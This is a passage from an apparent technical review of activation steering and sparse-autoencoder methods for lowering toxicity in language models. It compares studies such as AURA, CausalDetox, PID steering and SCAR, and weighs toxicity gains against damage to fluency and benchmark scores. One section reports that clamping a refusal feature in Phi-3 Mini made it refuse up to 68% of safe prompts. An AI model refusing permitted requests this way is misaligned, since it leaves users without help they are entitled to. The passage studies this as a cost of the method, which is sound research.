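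AURA can also reduce toxicity further than prompting alone. With Falcon-7B-instruct, prompts that asked for decent behaviour reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average, and adding AURA increased the reduction to a factor of 2.35. When prompts asked for toxic text, AURA roughly halved the toxicity, but it failed against some prompts that told the model to be unethical and foolish. The researchers suggest that the Wikipedia comments may not capture those traits.

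AURA also made the models assign lower probability to toxic text written by people. Their perplexity on Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic, including those labelled as identity hate, rose by a median of 193. This is the intended effect in a system that only writes new text, but a system that has to quote or analyse abuse might work less well as a result.

In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) looked for neurons specific to hate speech in GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They averaged the model's last-layer activations over 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments and fed the result into the model as if it were a word. They then switched off one neuron at a time and added up the sizes of the changes in the log-probabilities of a list of hate-related words. Because this measure ignores the direction of the changes, a neuron that suppresses these words can rank as high as one that promotes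 them.

They switched off the top ten neurons and had the model predict the last token of ten sentences from the same 2,000 comments, rather than write continuations. The correct token dropped to between 10,600th and 19,000th place in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Its average probability was 0.000005, lower than the 0.00002 that a random guess would give it.

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that the ten neurons are strongly tied to hate speech, but they tested no ordinary sentences for comparison. The last word of a hateful sentence is often an ordinary word, so ten neurons that the model needs to predict any text would produce the same result. Their separate test on gender does include a comparison. Switching off 11 "male" neurons cut the model's accuracy at identifying the gender of men in biographies from 98% to 5%, while its accuracy for women rose from 95% to 99%.

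### Choosing attention heads

AURA selects neurons by how well they detect toxicity, but the probing studies showed that a good detector need not influence the next word. In CausalDetox, Wang and colleagues try to select attention heads that cause toxic output, using a score called the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). For a feature that is either on or off, it is the probability that both of these hold for a text:

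- with the feature on, the text would be toxic
- with the feature off, the text would not be toxic

Nobody can observe the same text in both conditions, so the researchers estimate a lower bound from ordinary data. They fit a linear formula that predicts the toxicity label from a head's output z and from c, a summary of what all the heads share, such as topic and style:

predicted toxicity = b + β·z + γ·c

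With Δz and Δc for the deviations of z and c from their averages, the score of a head is proportional to

sum over all texts of [(β·Δz)² + 2(β·Δz)(γ·Δc)]

The squared part is large when the head's output changes the prediction a lot. The product is positive when the head and the shared context push the prediction in the same direction, and negative when they push it in opposite directions.

This is still a regression on recorded activations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have fully identified causes inside the model. Switching heads off gives more direct evidence. In Llama-3-8B, switching off the 36 highest-scoring heads cut toxicity by 16.4% and kept perplexity near its normal level. When they ranked heads by probe accuracy instead, switching off the top 12 raised toxicity by 3.1%, and switching off the top 36 nearly doubled perplexity.

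For steering, they compared their heads with those chosen by inference-time intervention (ITI), an earlier method that picks the heads with the most accurate probes. They took prompts and steering vectors from pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. ParaDetox supplied one set of pairs. For two others, the language model Vicuna-13B wrote a toxic and a polite version of sentences from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about groups, and from Implicit Hate, a collection of hate speech that is mostly indirect. The table gives average toxicity according to the classifier Detoxify, first without steering, then with ITI, then with CausalDetox:

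| Model | ToxiGen | Implicit Hate | ParaDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.250 → 0.208 → 0.183 | 0.299 → 0.236 → 0.214 | 0.475 → 0.379 → 0.364 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.178 → 0.164 → 0.139 | 0.228 → 0.195 → 0.155 | 0.387 → 0.358 → 0.348 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.159 → 0.133 → 0.121 | 0.236 → 0.217 → 0.194 | 0.310 → 0.283 → 0.248 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.256 → 0.173 → 0.152 | 0.283 → 0.167 → 0.145 | 0.456 → 0.435 → 0.381 |

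CausalDetox has the lowest score in all twelve comparisons. Its claimed advantage of "up to 5.34%" over earlier methods comes from Qwen-7B on ParaDetox, where its score is 0.0534 lower than ITI's on Detoxify's scale from 0 to 1, or about 12% lower in relative terms. In several of the other comparisons, the gap is smaller than the spread across repeated runs.

Perplexity rose only slightly in most cases, but a school mathematics test showed more damage, so a model can evidently lose some of its ability to reason while its prose still reads well. At the settings used for the main results, accuracy on the test fell from 51.4% to 46.7% in Llama-3-8B, from 75.0% to 71.5% in Qwen-7B, from 64.3% to 59.7% in Mistral-7B and from 46.0% to 40.5% in Vicuna-7B.

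Two of the researchers also rated 60 continuations per method without knowing which method had produced them. The share they marked as toxic fell from 24.0% without steering to 20.3% with ITI and 18.4% with CausalDetox. With 120 ratings for each method, CausalDetox had about seven fewer toxic ratings than the unsteered model and about two fewer than ITI. The effect is in the same direction as in the classifier's results, but there are too few ratings to establish a difference between the two ways of choosing heads.

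Building a separate vector for each prompt from its 256 nearest examples lowered Llama-3-8B's toxicity on ToxiGen slightly, from 0.183 with a single vector for all inputs to 0.173, but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8. With only the 64 nearest examples, toxicity was 0.236, hardly better than with no steering. Closer neighbours should have helped if toxic language took many forms that each needed their own direction, but averages over 64 examples may be too noisy.

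In a control with the 256-example version, steering random heads with the same retrieved examples cut toxicity by 2.1%, compared with 30.9% for the selected heads. Like AURA's random-neuron control, this result supports the conclusion that the location of the change matters.

A further control is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues shuffled the non-toxic partners among the retrieved pairs before computing the vector, and the benefit disappeared. But the formula they print for this control gives every pair equal weight:

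average of (non-toxic − toxic) = average of non-toxic − average of toxic

Reordering the non-toxic texts cannot change their average, so the vector should have stayed the same. Either the procedure differed from the formula or something else caused the loss, so the result is weak evidence that matched pairs matter.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) chooses heads by a different criterion. It selects specialised heads with the simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit algorithm and applies this method to toxic content, among other things.

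### Hate without slurs

Averaged over the four models, CausalDetox reduced the toxicity score by 28% on ToxiGen and 32% on Implicit Hate, which contain indirect hate, and by 18% on ParaDetox, which contains ruder text. The comparison is rough, but if the figures are taken at face value, hate without slurs was easier to remove than open insults.

A lower Detoxify score may not mean that the continuations are less hateful. Detoxify gives the ParaDetox texts an average toxicity of 0.89, but those from ToxiGen and Implicit Hate only 0.33 and 0.41. Part of the difference arises because ToxiGen and Implicit Hate also contain harmless sentences. The rest may arise because the classifier misses politely worded contempt, in the continuations as well as in the source texts. The score could then fall because the steered model uses fewer rude words, while the contempt remains.

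The way Vicuna produced the pairs adds to the uncertainty. It was told to write "a toxic version" of each sentence, and an easy way to do that is to add an insult. A vector built from such pairs may capture the added insults more than the indirect hostility of the original. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that implicit bias and subtler harm may persist after steering. Their human ratings could have helped resolve this, because a third of the continuations came from Implicit Hate, but they report only the average over all three datasets.

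AURA had the opposite result. Suau and colleagues also tested it on HONEST, a benchmark that counts hurtful completions, such as those containing derogatory terms from a word list. AURA cut the HONEST score by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6, compared with 1.3 to 2.2 on RealToxicityPrompts. A word list cannot measure hateful text that contains no slurs either, so neither study shows whether steering removes such text as well as it removes rudeness.

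### Scaling whole layers

Some researchers intervene on entire layers. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, average each layer's activations over toxic prompts and over neutral ones and add up the absolute differences:

S = |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + |Δ₃| + …

The Meow2X method multiplies the output of the highest-scoring layers by a factor below 1. In tests on five models of 1.1 to 3 billion parameters, with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and ParaDetox, it reduced toxicity by a reported average of 25%.

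A layer with generally large activations can have a large score S even if toxic prompts change those activations by only a small percentage, so the method may pick layers for their scale as well as for their link to toxicity. Scaling a layer down also weakens everything else it does. Fully deactivating the selected layers raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B on ParaDetox from 13 to 135. Milder scaling changed perplexity by less than 10.

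Beniwal and Singh also tried small permanent edits to the weights. Each edit subtracts a toxic direction when the incoming activation resembles the average for toxic prompts, and leaves activations at right angles to that average unchanged. They scored the output with two classifiers, Llama Guard and PolyGuard. These are some of the results for edits to feed-forward layers:

| Model and edit | Unsafe by Llama Guard | Unsafe by PolyGuard | Perplexity |
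|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.4% → 0.0% | 28.2% → 24.8% | 29.9 → 30.7 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 4.4% → 3.0% | 44.6% → 29.8% | 17.6 → 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.6% → 2.6% | 44.8% → 38.2% | 18.2 → 35.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, moderate edit | 2.2% → 1.0% | 37.8% → 32.2% | 22.2 → 24.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, strong edit | 2.2% → 0.0% | 39.8% → 0.0% | 22.2 → 9,297 |

The strong edit to Llama-3.2-3B produced the best toxicity scores but the worst text. Its output is incoherent, with a perplexity of 9,297, and neither classifier finds anything unsafe in it. The same kind of edit to Gemma-2-2B raised perplexity to 1,745, yet PolyGuard rated its output as more toxic by 21 percentage points. Degraded text can therefore raise or lower a toxicity score, and detecting the problem requires a separate measure of quality.

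The choice of classifier matters almost as much. On the unedited models, Llama Guard and PolyGuard scores for the same text differ by 25 to 40 percentage points. After some edits to attention layers, the output improved according to Llama Guard but worsened according to PolyGuard. Beniwal and Singh attribute this to refusals, which they say PolyGuard penalises and Llama Guard ignores. If so, PolyGuard partly measures unhelpfulness in these experiments.

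### Matching toxic activations to harmless ones

Steering one layer changes the input to the next, so vectors computed on the unsteered model may no longer fit. Activation transport (AcT), which Rodriguez and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore works through the layers in order, measuring at each one the gap between toxic and harmless activations that remains after the earlier layers have been steered. Mean-AcT then shifts the toxic activations by the difference in means. Linear-AcT also scales them to bring their spread closer to that of the harmless ones.

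Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the remaining gap as an error signal, as an engineer would treat the difference between a room's temperature and the thermostat setting. A correction proportional to the current error can leave a permanent offset when something keeps pushing the system away from its target. In a language model, the layers themselves do the pushing as they transform the activations. Engineers usually add two terms to remove the offset, and the result is called a PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative. With r(k) for the harmless mean minus the toxic mean at layer k, the vector to add at that layer is

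u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(1) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

K_p sets how strongly the controller responds to the current gap. K_i adds a correction for gaps in earlier layers, so the correction grows if the gap persists. K_d reduces the correction when the gap is closing, which limits overshoot. Suppose the gaps at three successive layers, measured along one direction, are 4, 3 and 2, and the three constants are 1, 0.05 and 0.01. The correction at the third layer is then 2 + 0.05 × 7 − 0.01 × 1 = 2.34, whereas a purely proportional controller would add 2.

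Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They scored toxicity with a RoBERTa classifier and, separately, with a language model as judge. In the table, activation addition and contrastive activation addition both add a fixed vector, which the contrastive version computes as a difference of means. The two AcT rows are for the layer-by-layer versions:

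| Method | Gemma2-2B: classifier | Gemma2-2B: judge | Gemma2-2B: MMLU | Llama3-8B: classifier | Llama3-8B: judge | Llama3-8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 13.42% | 53.1 | 5.80% | 15.00% | 65.3 |
| Activation addition | 3.96% | 13.43% | 53.0 | 5.57% | 15.73% | 65.5 |
| AURA | 2.12% | 9.04% | 53.0 | 1.90% | 8.12% | 65.5 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.20% | 5.35% | 51.7 | 1.82% | 6.70% | 64.3 |
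| ITI | 0.74% | 5.36% | 52.6 | 1.60% | 6.53% | 64.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.00% | 4.13% | 51.5 | 1.68% | 6.47% | 64.5 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.68% | 3.23% | 51.8 | 1.21% | 5.09% | 64.2 |
| PID | 0.51% | 2.90% | 51.3 | 0.72% | 4.36% | 64.5 |

The PID controller has the lowest toxicity on both models. The largest reduction that Nguyen and colleagues report is a factor of 8.2 on Gemma2-2B, where the toxicity rate measured by the classifier fell from 4.17% to 0.51%. They present this reduction as holding for the judge too, but the rate measured by the judge fell from 13.42% to 2.90%, a factor of 4.6. With a larger judge of 72 billion parameters, the factor was 4.2. Toxicity rates are much higher with the judges than with the classifier, both before and after steering, and some of the remaining toxicity may be text that the classifier misses.

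Contrastive activation addition, a simpler method, achieved most of PID's gain. It cut Gemma's toxicity by 71% as scored by the classifier and 60% as scored by the judge, while PID cut it by 88% and 78%. On Gemma, PID produced about two fewer toxic continuations per thousand than Mean-AcT by the classifier's count, which is within the variation between runs.

It is also unclear how much of PID's advantage comes from better vectors and how much from stronger steering. The integral term adds to the correction whenever earlier gaps point the same way. On Gemma, PID has a higher perplexity on Wikipedia than Mean-AcT (15.22 against 14.92) and a slightly lower MMLU score, as one would expect from stronger steering. On Llama, PID does better on both measures, but its continuations have a higher perplexity when Mistral-7B scores them. A fair comparison would tune each method until they degraded the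 model equally.

These percentages look much lower than the scores of around 0.38 in the AURA experiments, although the prompts come from the same collection. Much of the difference probably comes from how the results were counted, because Suau and colleagues aggregated 25 continuations of each prompt. For the same reason, comparing AURA's factor of 2.2 on Mistral-7B with PID's factor of 8.2 on Gemma2-2B is not a reliable measure of how much better PID is. In the direct comparison on Gemma, the two methods differ by a factor of 4.2 according to the classifier and 3.1 according to the judge.

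Other methods change how the shift is fitted. Like the local vectors in CausalDetox, *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (CHaRS) does not assume that one shift suits every text. LinEAS, which Maiorca also describes, learns the changes for all layers together instead of one layer after another.

### Model size

The models in these experiments are small. NEAT used a model with 774 million parameters, the layer-scaling study used models with at most 3 billion, the PID study ran its toxicity tests on models with 2 and 8 billion, and CausalDetox used models with 7 to 8 billion, plus one check at 13 billion. AURA covered the widest range, from 1.5 to 40 billion. All the models belong to families released in 2024 or earlier.

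Within a model family, the larger model was usually harder to steer. AURA reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.1 in Falcon-7B but 1.6 in Falcon-40B, and by 1.8 in MPT-7B but 1.6 in MPT-30B. CausalDetox lowered the score of Vicuna-7B by 10% to 32%, depending on the dataset. In Vicuna-13B, the best of four settings lowered it by 4%, from 0.213 to 0.204, and one setting raised it. Wang and colleagues say the Vicuna-13B test confirms that the method generalises to larger models, but these results are weak support for that claim.

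Beniwal and Singh conclude the opposite, that larger models respond better to targeted intervention. But their largest model has 3 billion parameters, and their five models come from five different families, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of architecture and training. The comparisons within families are less affected by this problem, but there are only three, and they give no reason to assume that a reduction measured at 7 billion parameters would carry over to a model many times that size.

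### What a harmless score can hide

Take the invented prompt "The refugees who moved into our street are", which an unsteered model continues with an insult. A steered model might write any of these instead:

- "my neighbours now, and two of their children go to the local school."
- "opposite the bakery, which opens at seven and sells out of rye bread by noon."
- "the refugees who moved into our street are the refugees who moved"

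A toxicity classifier would probably rate all three as harmless, although one reverses the attitude, one drifts to another subject and one repeats itself. Perplexity may not reveal the repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. It also wouldn't distinguish the remark about neighbours from the one about the bakery, since both are fluent.

The sample outputs from CausalDetox show such changes. Without steering, Llama-3-8B writes that illegal immigrants are "just here to steal jobs and commit crimes". With steering, it writes that they come to seek better opportunities and contribute to the economy. Similarly, a sentence that tells women to obey their husbands becomes one that calls the idea outdated. Both outputs stay on the subject but take the opposite side, which may suit a chatbot but not a rewrite of somebody's post.

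Researchers can detect some drift by measuring how similar a continuation is to its prompt, as Simai and colleagues did, but a reversed opinion can use nearly the same words as the original. A judge that rates subject and toxicity separately would be more informative because it would show how many continuations are both harmless and on the subject, which none of these studies reports. For example, if 95 of 100 steered continuations were harmless but 30 of those had left the subject, only 65 would be both.

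## Experiments that vary steering strength

Most continuation experiments report results for each method at a single strength that the researchers chose beforehand. Stronger steering usually removes more toxicity and does more damage to the text, but the two effects don't necessarily grow at the same rate.

### Why damage can outgrow the benefit

Each feed-forward block in GPT-2 ends by adding a fixed vector, the bias, to its output at every position. Subtracting αv from that output has exactly the same effect as changing the bias from b to b − αv. Training has already adjusted the bias, along with the other weights, to make the model's average loss as low as possible. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and perplexity is its exponential. At the lowest point of a smooth curve the slope is zero, so a small change in the bias hardly affects the loss. With L(α) for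 the average loss at strength α:

L(α) ≈ L(0) + gα + ½kα²

Here g is the slope at zero and k is the curvature, which measures how quickly the curve bends upwards. If training has reached a minimum, g is zero and only the squared term is left. But training did not minimise toxicity, and the researcher chose v because toxicity changes along it, so to a first approximation toxicity falls in proportion to α.

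Suppose that each unit of strength lowers a toxicity score by 0.1 and that ½k is 0.04:

| Strength | Fall in toxicity | Rise in loss | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.43 |

If the drop in toxicity is proportional to steering strength and the damage grows with the square of strength, raising the strength from 0.5 to 2 multiplies the benefit by 4 and the damage by 16. The third unit of strength removes as much toxicity as the first but does five times as much damage. Real toxicity scores also level off near zero, while the damage keeps growing.

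The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The model has a bias where the vector goes in, or its weights can imitate one. The blocks of Llama models have no biases, but their weights can do the same job if some combination of a block's inputs is about the same for every token.
- Training ended near a minimum, and the test text resembles the training text. Chat models go through further training with other goals, so their slope on Wikipedia text may not be zero.
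- The vector goes in at every position, as a bias does. Steering only some tokens is not a change of bias.
- The strength is small enough for higher powers of α not to matter.

Even when all of these hold, the slope is zero only on average over all text, and it can be positive for some text and negative for the rest. Suppose 5% of the training text concerns hostility towards groups, including news reports and complaints about it, and the model's loss on that text rises by 0.19 per unit of strength. If the loss on the other 95% falls by 0.01, the average slope is 0.05 × 0.19 − 0.95 × 0.01 = 0. The model would then get worse at predicting reports of abuse in direct proportion to the strength, but a test on general text would show almost no change at low strengths.

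### Alignment and helpfulness in Llama 2

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, arrive at the same two curves by a different route. They score each answer +1 if it shows the desired behaviour and −1 if it does not, so the average score B lies between −1 and 1. They assume that steering separates the two kinds of answer in the model's final activations. At strength r, the average score is then at least

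B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

B₀ is the score without steering, Δ measures how clearly steering separates good answers from bad ones, and λ converts steering strength into the size of the change in the final activation. The tanh function is S-shaped and nearly straight in the middle, which gives the linear benefit.

They define helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. Since the vector has nothing to do with the question, they assume that it shifts the scores of the candidate answers at random. These shifts do harm even when they average zero, because the model exponentiates scores to get probabilities. Suppose steering raises one wrong answer by s and lowers another by s, relative to the correct one. Their combined weight goes from 2 to

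eˢ + e⁻ˢ ≈ 2 + s²

The wrong answers gain 0.5% in weight when s is 0.1 and 54% when s is 1. The damage again grows roughly with the square of s, and this version needs no assumption about where training ended.

Wolf and colleagues tested both predictions on Llama 2 13B. They steered the pretrained model away from racist and harmful responses and the chat version towards them. Their racism score is based on whether the model agrees or disagrees with a racist statement, so it measures stance more directly than a toxicity classifier does. The behaviour followed the S-shaped curve, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the average score from negative to positive for every behaviour. The probability of correct MMLU answers peaked near zero strength and fell in a roughly parabolic curve on both sides. Performance on a coding test followed the same pattern. The researchers judged the loss at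 2.5 to be moderate.

The curves match in shape, but Wolf and colleagues fitted them with free parameters, and any smooth peak looks like a parabola near its top. The fitted values of Δλ were between 0.5 and 3, while direct estimates from the activations were only 0.1 to 0.4.

The theorem on helpfulness also proves less than the graphs suggest, because it sets only a ceiling on the probability of a correct answer. Leaving out a small correction, the ceiling is

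P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · a · (1 + κ²r²/2)]

P₀ is the probability without steering, κ sets how fast the ceiling falls, and a measures how tight the ceiling is, with 1 being the tightest. The researchers found that a was at most 0.5. If P₀ is 0.8 and both a and κ are 0.5, the ceiling starts at 0.89 and drops below 0.8 only when the strength passes 2.8. Below that strength, the evidence of damage in such a case comes from the measurements, not the theorem.

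### Sparse autoencoders

The directions in those experiments came from pairs of contrasting texts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a large dictionary of directions without needing pairs or labels. It is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations. An encoder turns each activation h into a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the list:

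f = ReLU(Eh + b₁)

rebuilt h = Df + b₂

E and D are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps few entries of f active. Each entry of f is an SAE feature, and the matching column of D is its direction. Because only a few features are active at once, many of them respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as legal language or swearing.

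For one token of the post about the council, a hypothetical SAE might assign 3 to an insult feature, 2 to a housing feature and 0 to every other feature. The decoder would rebuild the activation as 3 times the insult direction plus 2 times the housing direction, plus the constant b₂. Ablating the insult feature changes the 3 to 0 and keeps the housing part. A researcher can also take the insult direction from the dictionary and subtract a multiple of it, as with any steering vector.

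### Toxic features in GPT-2 and Gemma

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested both options on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B with publicly available SAEs. To find toxic features, they fed in a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms. They listed the five features with the highest activations and, separately, the ten that were active on the most tokens. They then read automatically generated descriptions of these features and discarded the irrelevant features, which left three to eight per layer. Features chosen by frequency worked better, and the main results use those.

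The researchers steered at two layers in each model, one near the middle and one later. They compared three rules:

- Constant steering subtracts the direction at every token.
- Per-input steering also subtracts it at every token, but only if at least one token in the text activates the feature above a threshold.
- Per-token steering subtracts it only at the tokens that pass the threshold.

The threshold was a tenth of each feature's maximum activation. Steering with many features at once can garble the text, so constant steering used only the most effective feature and per-input steering used only the most active one. Per-token steering used every feature that passed the threshold.

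The strengths ranged from 0.5 to 2.5, in units of the feature's maximum activation on the SAE's training data. At strength 1, constant steering subtracts as much of the toxic direction as the most extreme training example contained, even from a token that contains none.

Each model wrote up to 20 tokens to continue each of 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and Detoxify scored the results. Ablation lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Constant steering lowered it much more, since ablation can only remove a feature's existing activation. In GPT-2, steering with one feature at layer 5 brought toxicity close to zero at strengths 2.0 and 2.5. In Gemma, toxicity fell to 0.11 at strength 2.5.

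Goyal and colleagues checked fluency by having GPT-4o-mini rate 250 sampled continuations as coherent, somewhat incoherent or incoherent. With constant steering at strength 1.5 or more, almost everything GPT-2 wrote was incoherent. The near-zero toxicity at strength 2.0 was therefore measured on almost entirely incoherent text. So was the strong constant steering result for GPT-2 that beat five other detoxification methods, including fine-tuning and prompting. At strength 0.5, fluency was about normal, but much more of the toxicity remained.

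Constant steering hardly changed Gemma's fluency at any strength up to 2.5, although here too it beat the other methods from 1.5 upwards. This is consistent with the quadratic argument, which leaves the size of k open. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the reason may be Gemma's much larger size than GPT-2 Small or its SAE's different activation function, but they did not test these explanations separately. The experiment may also have missed milder damage because it used a three-level scale and 20-token continuations.

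The two conditional rules kept GPT-2 far more readable than constant steering did, at the price of a smaller reduction in toxicity. Per-token steering left its toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher than per-input steering. In Gemma both came close to constant steering, and per-token steering was the better of the two at layer 20. One combination did hurt Gemma, as per-input steering at layer 20 and strength 2.5 produced noticeably more incoherent text. (Other methods that steer only when a test detects toxicity differ mainly in the test.)

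On standard benchmarks, the models scored about the same with and without steering, even at the maximum strength. The largest drops were about 6% for GPT-2 on a test of yes-or-no questions and 2% for Gemma on a test of logical inference. Goyal and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-2 kept its knowledge and merely struggled to find replacement words. But a model can evidently keep its scores on these benchmarks even when it can no longer write a sentence. They are mostly multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of ready-made answers, so a shift that affects all the answers alike cancels out. GPT-2 Small also does little better than guessing on several of them, so its scores have little room to fall.

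When Goyal and colleagues repeated their main Gemma experiments with an SAE of about 65,000 features instead of about 16,000, toxicity after constant steering was 0.062 higher on average. They attribute this to feature splitting, in which one broad feature of a small SAE becomes several narrow ones in a large SAE. For example, earlier research found that a feature for words starting with L split into one for the uppercase letter and one for the lowercase letter. If a toxicity feature splits this way, steering with one of the resulting features doesn't affect the others. When the researchers added up the directions of all the toxic features in the larger SAE, the difference in toxicity between the two SAEs shrank to 0.01 and fluency did not drop.

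These results may not apply well to hate speech. The features come from a list of crude words, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of toxicity misses hateful and extremist language. For example, the sentence "Refugees are unclean by nature" might not activate any of the chosen features, and both conditional rules would then leave it unchanged.

### A refusal feature that lowered general performance

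O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that steering a single feature did far more damage. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, to refuse dangerous requests more often, so they amplified a feature instead of suppressing one. To choose it, they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 features active in its refusal. They then amplified candidate features one at a time and counted refusals on 250 test prompts. Feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect.

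Steering consisted of clamping, which means fixing the feature at a constant value whatever the text. The table compares two values with the unsteered model and with a prompt that told the model to consider safety. The refusal columns are for WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics:

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
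|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the clamp by a fifth, from 10 to 12, increases the gain in refusals of unsafe prompts by about the same proportion, from 32.3 to 37.7 points. The loss on MMLU more than triples, from 10.2 to 32.8 points, where a quadratic rule would give 14.7. At these strengths damage grows much faster than the square of the clamp value, so the higher powers left out of the simple argument must matter. This is only a rough test of the rule, because a clamp replaces the feature's natural value instead of adding a fixed amount to it.

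O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered model's accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including mathematics. The model did not refuse any benchmark questions, so refusals do not explain the drop. It picked answer C far more often than any other.

They also checked whether safety features are unusually entangled with general ability. Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious link to safety, sometimes damaged the scores even more. In one answer, the steered model wrote that the computer scientist Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Amplifying refusal in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered accuracy on MMLU, from 68.0% to 59.1% at a clamp of 2.5. The damage therefore seems to come from the steering method, not the feature's subject.

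Several differences could explain why Goyal and colleagues saw so little of this. O'Brien and colleagues steered an early layer and increased a feature's activation on every token. Their unsteered model also scored well above chance, and on GSM8K it had to write out its reasoning, where one bad step spoils the answer. CausalDetox likewise made models worse at school mathematics while perplexity barely changed. A fair test of a toxicity feature would run the same demanding benchmarks at every strength. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar recommendation and reports that steering vectors tend to degrade performance, often severely, and that many studies either do not measure this or measure it in ways that understate it.

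### Training one feature on toxicity labels

An ordinary SAE offers no guarantee that any of its features stands for toxicity. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, reserve one for it. They train an SAE on the output of one feed-forward block in Llama3-8B and add a second goal to the usual one:

total loss = rebuilding error + error in predicting toxicity from z₀

The number z₀ is the value of the reserved feature before ReLU. The model's own weights stay fixed. The toxicity labels come from Perspective API, and every token receives the score of its whole prompt. The researchers expect the labels of irrelevant words to average out, since words like "the" occur in both harmless and toxic prompts.

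The trained feature tracked toxicity much better than the best feature of an ordinary SAE, including on ToxicChat, a collection of user messages not used in training. To steer, Härle and colleagues multiplied z₀ by a factor between −100 and 100, where 1 means no steering, and replaced the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction. They stopped at 100 because larger factors pushed the text out of the model's normal range.

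Steering lowered the toxicity of continuations by about 15% on average and by up to 30% for the most toxic prompts. Scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, stayed about the same at steering strengths from −100 to 100. Steering with an ordinary SAE produced nonsense, so the labelled feature does seem to limit the damage to the text. But Perspective both supplied the training labels and scored the results, so any systematic error in its ratings would affect both.

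Because z₀ predicts the label, it is positive for tokens that look toxic and negative for tokens that look harmless. Multiplying z₀ by −100 turns 2 into −200, as intended, but also turns −2 into 200. Taken literally, the formula pushes harmless-looking tokens towards toxicity, which may be one reason why the most toxic prompts benefited most.

Härle and colleagues give two examples of steered text. One prompt is about the "stupidity" of the American government in considering Iran's Revolutionary Guards a terrorist group. Without steering, the model goes on to call Americans stupid. With steering, it writes that the White House "will have made a big mistake", which keeps the criticism but drops the insult. In the other example, the steered text drifts off topic and promises a free T-shirt.

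### Keeping activations in their normal range

If damage comes from pushing activations to places they never reach on ordinary text, one remedy is to limit the push. In-distribution steering adjusts the strength so that the result stays within the range the model normally produces. Suppose harmless texts average 1 along the toxic direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and toxic texts average 6. Subtracting 5 moves an average toxic text to 1 but an average harmless one to −4, five standard deviations below normal. A gentler rule sets an upper limit t and removes only the excess:

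h' = h − max(0, h·u − t)u

As before, u is the direction scaled to length one. With t at 1, the toxic text still moves to 1 and the harmless text stays where it is. CausalDetox applies the same idea less strictly, scaling each vector by the usual spread of a head's activations.

The rule also limits the benefit of steering, because it can only lower an activation to a normal value along one direction, which does not make the whole activation normal. If the text attacks refugees, for example, setting hostility to an ordinary level leaves the other features of an attack in the activation, and the model may never have processed that combination.

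### Angle and length

The strength α also controls two changes at once, because adding a vector alters both the direction and the length of an activation. For example, a steering vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation turns it by 45 degrees if the activation has length 10, but by only about 11 degrees if it has length 50. The same α can therefore turn one token's activation much more than the next token's.

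Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated changes in the direction of activations from changes in their length. They studied seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, including one of online comments labelled for toxicity. They first trained probes on the raw activations, on activations rescaled to the same length, and on the lengths alone. The rescaled activations were about as informative as the raw ones, while the lengths alone were close to useless. The models seem to encode toxicity, like truthfulness and sentiment, in the direction of activations rather than their length.

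This finding supports spherical steering, which rotates an activation and keeps its length. With r for the length, u for the steering direction, w for the direction of everything else in the activation and γ for the desired alignment with u:

h' = r(γu + √(1 − γ²)w)

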